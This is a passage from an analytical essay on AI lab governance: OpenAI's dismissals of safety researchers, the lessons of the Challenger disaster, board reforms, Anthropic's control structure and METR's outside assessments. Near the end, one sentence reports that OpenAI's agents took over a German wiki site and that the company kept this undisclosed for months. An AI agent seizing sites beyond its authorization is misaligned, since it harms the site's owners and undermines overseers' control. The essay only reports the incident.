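A comparison with other employees could help either side. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing. If OpenAI dismissed people just for supporting it publicly, hundreds of employees would have been eligible for dismissal. The three were more prominent than most signatories, though, and Korbak and Balesni had unusually close contact with outside researchers. Better comparisons would be employees who used disappearing messages with people outside the company, or who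 opened an email in an inbox they should no longer have been able to see. OpenAI's explanation would look weaker if it only warned those who did not work on safety, such as salespeople, and stronger if it dismissed them too.

Sayidali and colleagues mention another possible comparison, a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her case would suggest a pattern only if that accusation was a pretext too. Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, co-wrote both this article and the commentary on the October dismissals, so they are not independent judgements.

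Courts often treat changing explanations as a sign of pretext. OpenAI's public explanation has stayed much the same, but it is so general that it would be hard to contradict. "Trust" could cover a leak, a careless click or a personal dislike, much as it could in 2023. There is also some tension between OpenAI's statements to the press. It told NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of the problem, as Korbak says. But according to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR when it spoke to Fortune. The company may be vague because its lawyers expect a lawsuit or because it wants to protect former employees' privacy, so this is only weak evidence that it is hiding something.

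A written policy would be much more informative. OpenAI calls its rules "clear", but the researchers say it was developing some of them as it went along. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI did not directly answer a question about which policies the researchers had broken. A court could ask for the policy as it stood when Korbak spoke to METR, the agreement that gave METR access, and any advice he received. Wang's account should be easy to check, because her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive would be dated. Even if her account is accurate, OpenAI might have honestly thought she was lying. Courts usually ask whether the employer believed its reason, so an honest mistake would not be retaliation.

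The disappearing messages are harder to interpret. Someone passing on secrets would probably use them, but so would many people who worry about security. Their value as evidence depends on how common they were among OpenAI's researchers and whether a policy banned using them for work. The lost messages may also have been the best evidence of what the three did or didn't share.

If a researcher showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Notes from the investigation might show that OpenAI decided on dismissal before any decision-maker knew about the report. They might also show that it considered a warning and why it rejected one.

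### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, also over an alleged leak. The detailed account is Aschenbrenner's own, as thezvi notes. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo about OpenAI's weak protection against theft by foreign spies. He said he shared it with some board members after a security incident, and the company then gave him a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

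Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of giving him another warning. If so, OpenAI might have punished him for sharing the document but chosen dismissal over something milder because of the memo. The memo would then be a but-for cause of the dismissal, even if sharing the document was also a real reason. OpenAI said the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and no court has decided between the two accounts.

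Aschenbrenner's case is similar to Balesni's, since both men shared safety documents with outsiders and said they had removed the sensitive parts. But Aschenbrenner described a specific statement about which reason was decisive, and Balesni has not. Giving a memo to directors is also closer than talking to an outside group to the internal reporting that California now protects under SB 53, though that law did not exist in 2024.

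### Why a verdict is not a history

A court has to choose a winner even when the evidence is unclear, and the burden of proof determines which side that is. Suppose the evidence shows that the Marram engineer's warning influenced her dismissal, but also that there was a 60% chance, to use an invented number, that Marram would have dismissed her anyway over the files. A historian could report that probability and stop there. Under a rule like the one in *Gross*, the engineer would lose, because there is only a 40% chance that she would have kept her job if she hadn't given the warning. Under *Mt. Healthy*, Marram would win, because 60% is more likely than not. Under California's whistleblower laws, the engineer would win, because 60% falls short of clear and convincing evidence.

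If the chance were exactly 50%, the engineer would still lose under *Gross*, but Marram would lose under *Mt. Healthy*, even though its motives are the same in both cases. Lawmakers and judges choose a rule partly by deciding which mistake is worse: leaving a whistleblower without a remedy or making an employer pay for a dismissal it would have carried out anyway. So a verdict for the engineer in California wouldn't show that she would probably have kept her job without the warning.

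Many employment disputes never reach a verdict. Companies settle to avoid legal costs and publicity, and former employees settle because they need the money or want to move on. A settlement usually includes a denial of wrongdoing and may require both sides to keep quiet. Even a large payment is weak evidence of motive, since a company might pay it to keep unrelated documents private. Some employment contracts require disputes to go to private arbitrators, whose decisions the public may never see.

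A lawsuit can give historians useful evidence regardless of who wins. Musk lost his case, but it produced Sutskever's deposition and Murati's text messages. If Korbak, Balesni or Wang sued, the most useful evidence might be OpenAI's investigation file, though an early settlement could keep it private.

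## How do wrong explanations produce wrong lessons for lab governance?

People study a crisis partly to prevent the next one, and a wrong explanation can lead them to fix the wrong thing. The loss of NASA's space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented example. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. A presidential commission found that the contractor's engineers had objected the night before to launching in the cold, and that NASA managers had gone ahead without telling their superiors about the dispute. O-rings had been coming back damaged from flights for years. The commission's report suggested that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly broken safety rules.

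The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this at first, and chose NASA as a case for her research on misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that in the 13th month of her research she checked three of the most controversial apparent violations against NASA's own rules and found that the managers had followed them. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review. The commission also took "acceptable risk" as a sign of recklessness, but engineers used the phrase in their risk assessments for every part of the shuttle.

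Vaughan concluded that engineers and managers had together grown used to O-ring damage. When a flight returned with a damaged O-ring, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return became a reason to accept more damage. She called this the *normalization of deviance*. Tight budgets and a crowded schedule made compromises seem normal. Each level of review also passed a shorter summary to the level above, so an argument that had taken all day at the lowest level was cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the highest.

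These explanations call for different remedies. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan describes the common view that corporate wrongdoers are "amoral calculators". If NASA's managers fit that description, the agency should have replaced them and increased the penalties. According to *Astronomy*, the dominant explanation until 1996 was groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts. If that was the cause, the remedy would be to encourage dissent, but NASA's pre-launch review was already adversarial and open to everyone. Vaughan thought that new managers with the same budgets, precedents and summaries would make the same mistakes.

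In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch, Diane Vaughan predicted another accident, and in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry. The accident alone is weak support for her theory, because the shuttle was dangerous and another loss was fairly likely whichever explanation was right. The stronger evidence is that few of the senior managers from 1986 were still at NASA when she made her prediction, and that she found the same causes at work in 2003.

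### Objections to Vaughan

Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related criticism in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He thought Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation, and that managers had overruled the engineers because they had the power to do so.

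Vaughan's evidence weakens the picture of careful engineers and reckless managers. Boisjoly himself had accepted the risk on earlier flights. Fifteen working engineers joined the discussion the night before the launch, but the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching. Those seven did object, though, and Vaughan's account explains years of flying with damaged seals better than it explains why managers rejected a specific warning. An organization that learned only her lesson might excuse people who should have listened.

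Vaughan sent her manuscript to the participants she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly disputed her interpretation. The lack of other objections is weaker support than it sounds, because her account cleared several of them of misconduct.

### Learning from a single crisis

OpenAI's board had dismissed a chief executive only once, so there were no similar cases to compare. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two ways an organization can learn from such rare events. It can experience the event more richly, or it can simulate experience it hasn't had.

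To follow the first strategy, a lab could collect several people's interpretations of OpenAI's crisis and study the smaller decisions within it, such as the directors' decision not to publish their evidence and Microsoft's offer of jobs to the whole staff. Each decision might hold a lesson that is hard to see from the final outcome.

A lab could study near misses, such as Altman's failed attempt to remove D'Angelo in April 2023. If it had succeeded, the board might not have had the votes to dismiss Altman in November. The attempt exposed a weakness in how OpenAI chose its directors. A lab could also rehearse a weekend in which its board dismisses the chief executive on Friday and most of the staff threaten to leave by Monday.

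Both strategies still leave researchers with only one crisis to study. Studying it closely can reveal how a board might fail, but not how often boards fail in that way.

### What each explanation recommends

The first four explanations in this table concern Altman's removal, and the last concerns his return.

| Explanation | Reform it recommends | Would it have helped in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| The directors feared a product or the pace of development | A safety veto, held by people who do not report to the chief executive | Probably not much: no public evidence shows that they wanted to stop a release |
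| They no longer believed Altman | Independent checks on what executives tell directors, such as direct access to lawyers and safety staff | Probably a lot: they could have asked Kwon what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo |
| Altman and the directors were fighting over board seats | Succession and voting rules, such as fixed terms, deadlines for filling vacancies and an agreed interim successor | Probably: the directors would have had less reason to hurry |
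| Directors sympathetic to effective altruism seized control | Disclosure of affiliations, and limits on how many directors share one | Probably not: the evidence for a coup is weak |
| Employees and investors forced the board to give way | Limits on their leverage, such as share sales that go ahead whoever is chief executive | Perhaps: employees would have had less to lose from the dismissal |

A reform that solves one problem can make another worse. A lab that decides OpenAI's crisis was a struggle for power might require five of six votes to dismiss a chief executive. That would make coups harder, but it would also have protected Altman in 2023 even if every accusation against him had been true, because only four directors were willing to vote against him.

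Limiting employees' leverage is risky too, because employees who can force a board to take back a dishonest executive by threatening to leave can also use that threat to make an executive stop a dangerous project. A contract that barred a partner such as Microsoft from hiring a lab's staff might also be unenforceable in California, which strongly protects people's freedom to change jobs.

### Two opposite mistakes

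A lab that sees a safety dispute where there was none may create a veto that doesn't work. OpenAI already had an internal safety board, and the directors' complaint was that Altman had misreported its decisions and the scope of its authority. A stronger veto would not have solved this problem, because people can't block a release they haven't heard about or wrongly believe is exempt.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that safety had nothing to do with the crisis. A reader who relied on WilmerHale's summary could easily make it, and might recommend more experienced directors and better relations between executives. But three of the incidents that McCauley confirmed concerned safety reviews of models. If those reviews were unreliable, better relations between executives would not have fixed them.

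Vaughan's work suggests a third possibility, that releasing models without a full review had become normal at OpenAI. A test of GPT-4 went ahead in India without one. This may have been a single lapse, but if several executives regarded such exceptions as routine, dismissing Altman would not have ended them. An investigator would need to find out how many other releases had skipped a review, who had approved them and what the rules said at the time. The focus on whether Altman lied may have distracted people from these questions. Times Higher Education quotes a similar point from Vaughan's book, that attention to managers and rule violations "deflected attention" from what engineers and managers had come to accept together.

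### What OpenAI changed in 2024

OpenAI announced its reforms in March 2024 together with WilmerHale's finding that the directors had lost trust in Altman. Some of the reforms fit that finding. A stricter policy on conflicts of interest addresses problems like Altman's undisclosed ownership of the startup fund. An anonymous hotline lets employees report an executive without secretly collecting screenshots. The announcement did not say who would read the reports, and the hotline would help directors check what a chief executive tells them only if complaints about him reached them without passing through his staff.

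The reforms did less about the board's poor planning. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. A succession plan would address this, but the announcement didn't mention one.

Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, which brought the total to seven. If a majority could still dismiss the chief executive, four of the other six directors would now be enough. In 2023, when Altman and Brockman were both on the board, all four of the other directors had to agree. The larger board could therefore dismiss Altman without unanimity among the rest, although the new directors might also have been less willing to do it.

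The three new directors had held senior posts at the Gates Foundation, Sony and Instacart, and none was a specialist in AI safety. McCauley had complained that Altman delayed the appointment of one, so this part of the dispute remained unresolved in March. Later that year, OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher who works on safety, to the board and gave a committee he chaired the power to delay releases. This power is close to the safety veto in the table, and its value depends on how much the committee learns about each model.

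### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic gave a group of outsiders power over its board before OpenAI's crisis, so it would be wrong to call this a lesson from that crisis. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the arrangement on 28 October 2023, three weeks before Altman's removal. The trust would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three, a majority. It was also entitled to advance notice of certain important decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees to have no financial interest in it. The trust therefore addresses the risk that the people who choose directors will put their own money ahead of the mission.

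Anthropic disclosed a second source of control in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

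The founders' share mainly protects the company from its shareholders. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) had reported a warning that investors might be able to block the mission. Under the structure in the filing, public shareholders generally can't decide any vote. But investors pressured OpenAI's board in 2023 without voting. Microsoft's power came from its money, its servers and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, but they also supply the company with computing power, so they could still have a lot of influence in a crisis.

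The founders' control does nothing to help a board that distrusts a founder. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela is president and chair of the board, as Brockman was at OpenAI until November 2023. The trust's directors are a majority and could presumably vote to dismiss either of them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That would give formal power to the kind of alliance that informally brought Altman back to OpenAI. People who think OpenAI's directors were reckless will see this as a safeguard, while those who think the directors were right will see it as a way for a dishonest founder to survive.

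Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be good at noticing when an executive is evasive, but they would need help judging whether a model is dangerous.

The founders' motives are as hard to separate here as in the earlier cases. They may want control to protect Anthropic's mission, but founders who have no mission often want control too. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

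### Letting outsiders check

In October 2026, Anthropic gave researchers from METR access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it did so because it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Сизов (2026) reports the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask them to delay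 publication.

These assessors check what a company says about its models, which outsiders can't do themselves. One of METR's first assessments under the new arrangement at Anthropic is an example. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, putting the most likely figure just below two and saying the real one could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's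 early-warning threshold.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying it could help competitors. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, which they usually can't tell from a company's own summary.

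Such assessors could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023 with only some of their complaints. Someone with access to the release records might have told them about the test in India. But nobody evaluating models would have noticed that Altman had misquoted McCauley or that he owned the startup fund. Employees also need to know what they are allowed to tell the assessors, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of its contact for METR shows.

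### Choosing a reform without knowing the cause

A lab often has to choose a reform before anyone has established what went wrong at another lab. Suppose a lab can make only one of three reforms and is considering three explanations of OpenAI's crisis. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to a safety dispute, 0.5 to lost trust and 0.3 to a power contest. The table shows how much good each reform would do if each explanation were right. The probabilities and scores are invented.

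| Reform | Safety dispute (0.2) | Lost trust (0.5) | Power contest (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety veto | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Independent checks | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Voting rules | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4.4 |

The expected value is the average score, weighted by the probabilities. For the veto, it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.3. A lab that was certain the explanation was a safety dispute would look only at the first column and choose the veto, which has the lowest expected value of the three. Independent checks have the highest expected value, although they score highest in only one column, because they do some good whichever explanation is right.

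The lab does not need precise probabilities to make this choice. If the relative probabilities of the other two explanations stay the same, the veto becomes better than independent checks only when the probability of a safety dispute exceeds about 47%. Voting rules become the best choice when the probability of a power contest exceeds about 44%. People who disagree about OpenAI's crisis could therefore still agree on independent checks, as long as their probabilities stay below these thresholds.

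The probabilities should describe the lab's next crisis, though, and the explanation of OpenAI's last crisis is only evidence about what the next one will be like. A lab whose employees think its strongest models are too dangerous to release, as many at Anthropic and OpenAI did by late 2026, might think a real safety dispute is much more likely than it was in 2023. If the lab raised that probability to 50%, the veto would score about 5.8 and independent checks about 5.6.

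The columns also leave out mixtures. For example, executives might mislead directors about a model that really is dangerous. A veto and independent checks could then be worth more together than the sum of their separate scores. An analyst who thinks such a mixture is likely should give it its own column, for the same reason that "both needed" had its own row in the investigation of Marram's delay.

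The example also shows how much the lab would gain by finding out what happened. Learning for certain that the cause was a safety dispute would let the lab switch from independent checks to a veto, which raises the score from 5 to 10. This has a probability of 0.2, so it adds 1.0 to the score on average. Learning that the cause was a power contest raises the score from 3 to 9 with probability 0.3, which adds 1.8. A perfect investigation would therefore raise the average score by 2.8. In this example, learning whether the directors were fighting over seats would be more useful than learning whether they feared a product.

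### Records that would help

A board could make later investigations much easier by asking each director to write a short private note before an important vote. In it, she would give her reasons, list the evidence she had seen herself and the milder steps she had considered, and state whether she would still vote the same way if a particular accusation turned out to be false. If McCauley had written such a note on 15 November 2023, it might have shown which of her six complaints were decisive, and one from D'Angelo would have been even more useful.

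Minutes should also record dissents and doubts, including those of people who then vote with the majority. If one of OpenAI's directors had asked whether anyone had spoken to Kwon, recording the question might have made the others less willing to vote without an answer. An investigator also needs to hear from people on both sides of an argument, as the commission's choice of witnesses from NASA's last meeting shows.

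Publishing the evidence from an investigation lets other people correct its conclusions. The Challenger commission had three months and relied on staff summaries of interviews. The National Archives kept more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews, which allowed Vaughan to show that the commission had misread NASA's rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can check WilmerHale's work in this way. Companies can also keep an incident secret. Nolan reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and did not disclose it until independent researchers did.

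All these records have drawbacks. Directors who expect others to read their notes may write less, or argue by telephone instead. Sutskever was so afraid of discovery that he reportedly sent his memos as disappearing messages, and a rule requiring him to file them might have kept him from writing them at all.

Notes also create legal risks, since a court can order a company to hand them over. A director who wrote that an employee "keeps going to the regulator" would have given that employee strong evidence of retaliation. Notes can also help an honest board, because a dated one could prove that the board decided on a dismissal before it knew about any report. A company could send all its notes through its lawyers to keep them out of court, but then historians might never see them either.

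Some directors would write what they want future readers to believe. At a lab with a safety mission, a director with a grudge could record a safety concern, which would make her pretext look better documented. Asking about specific facts makes this harder. It is easy to write "I am worried about safety", but a director who has to name the test results she read and the date she read them risks being caught if she didn't read them. Even a dishonest note stops her from inventing a new reason after she sees how people react.

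A board could reduce some of these drawbacks by sealing the notes with an outside custodian for five years, unless an agreed investigator or a court asks for them earlier. The delay would protect candour but make the notes less useful to a lab that must choose reforms within months. METR's arrangement with Anthropic may be a better model for such a lab. Under a similar arrangement, a law firm that investigated a dismissal could publish its own conclusions without a company veto and say where the company had removed important evidence.
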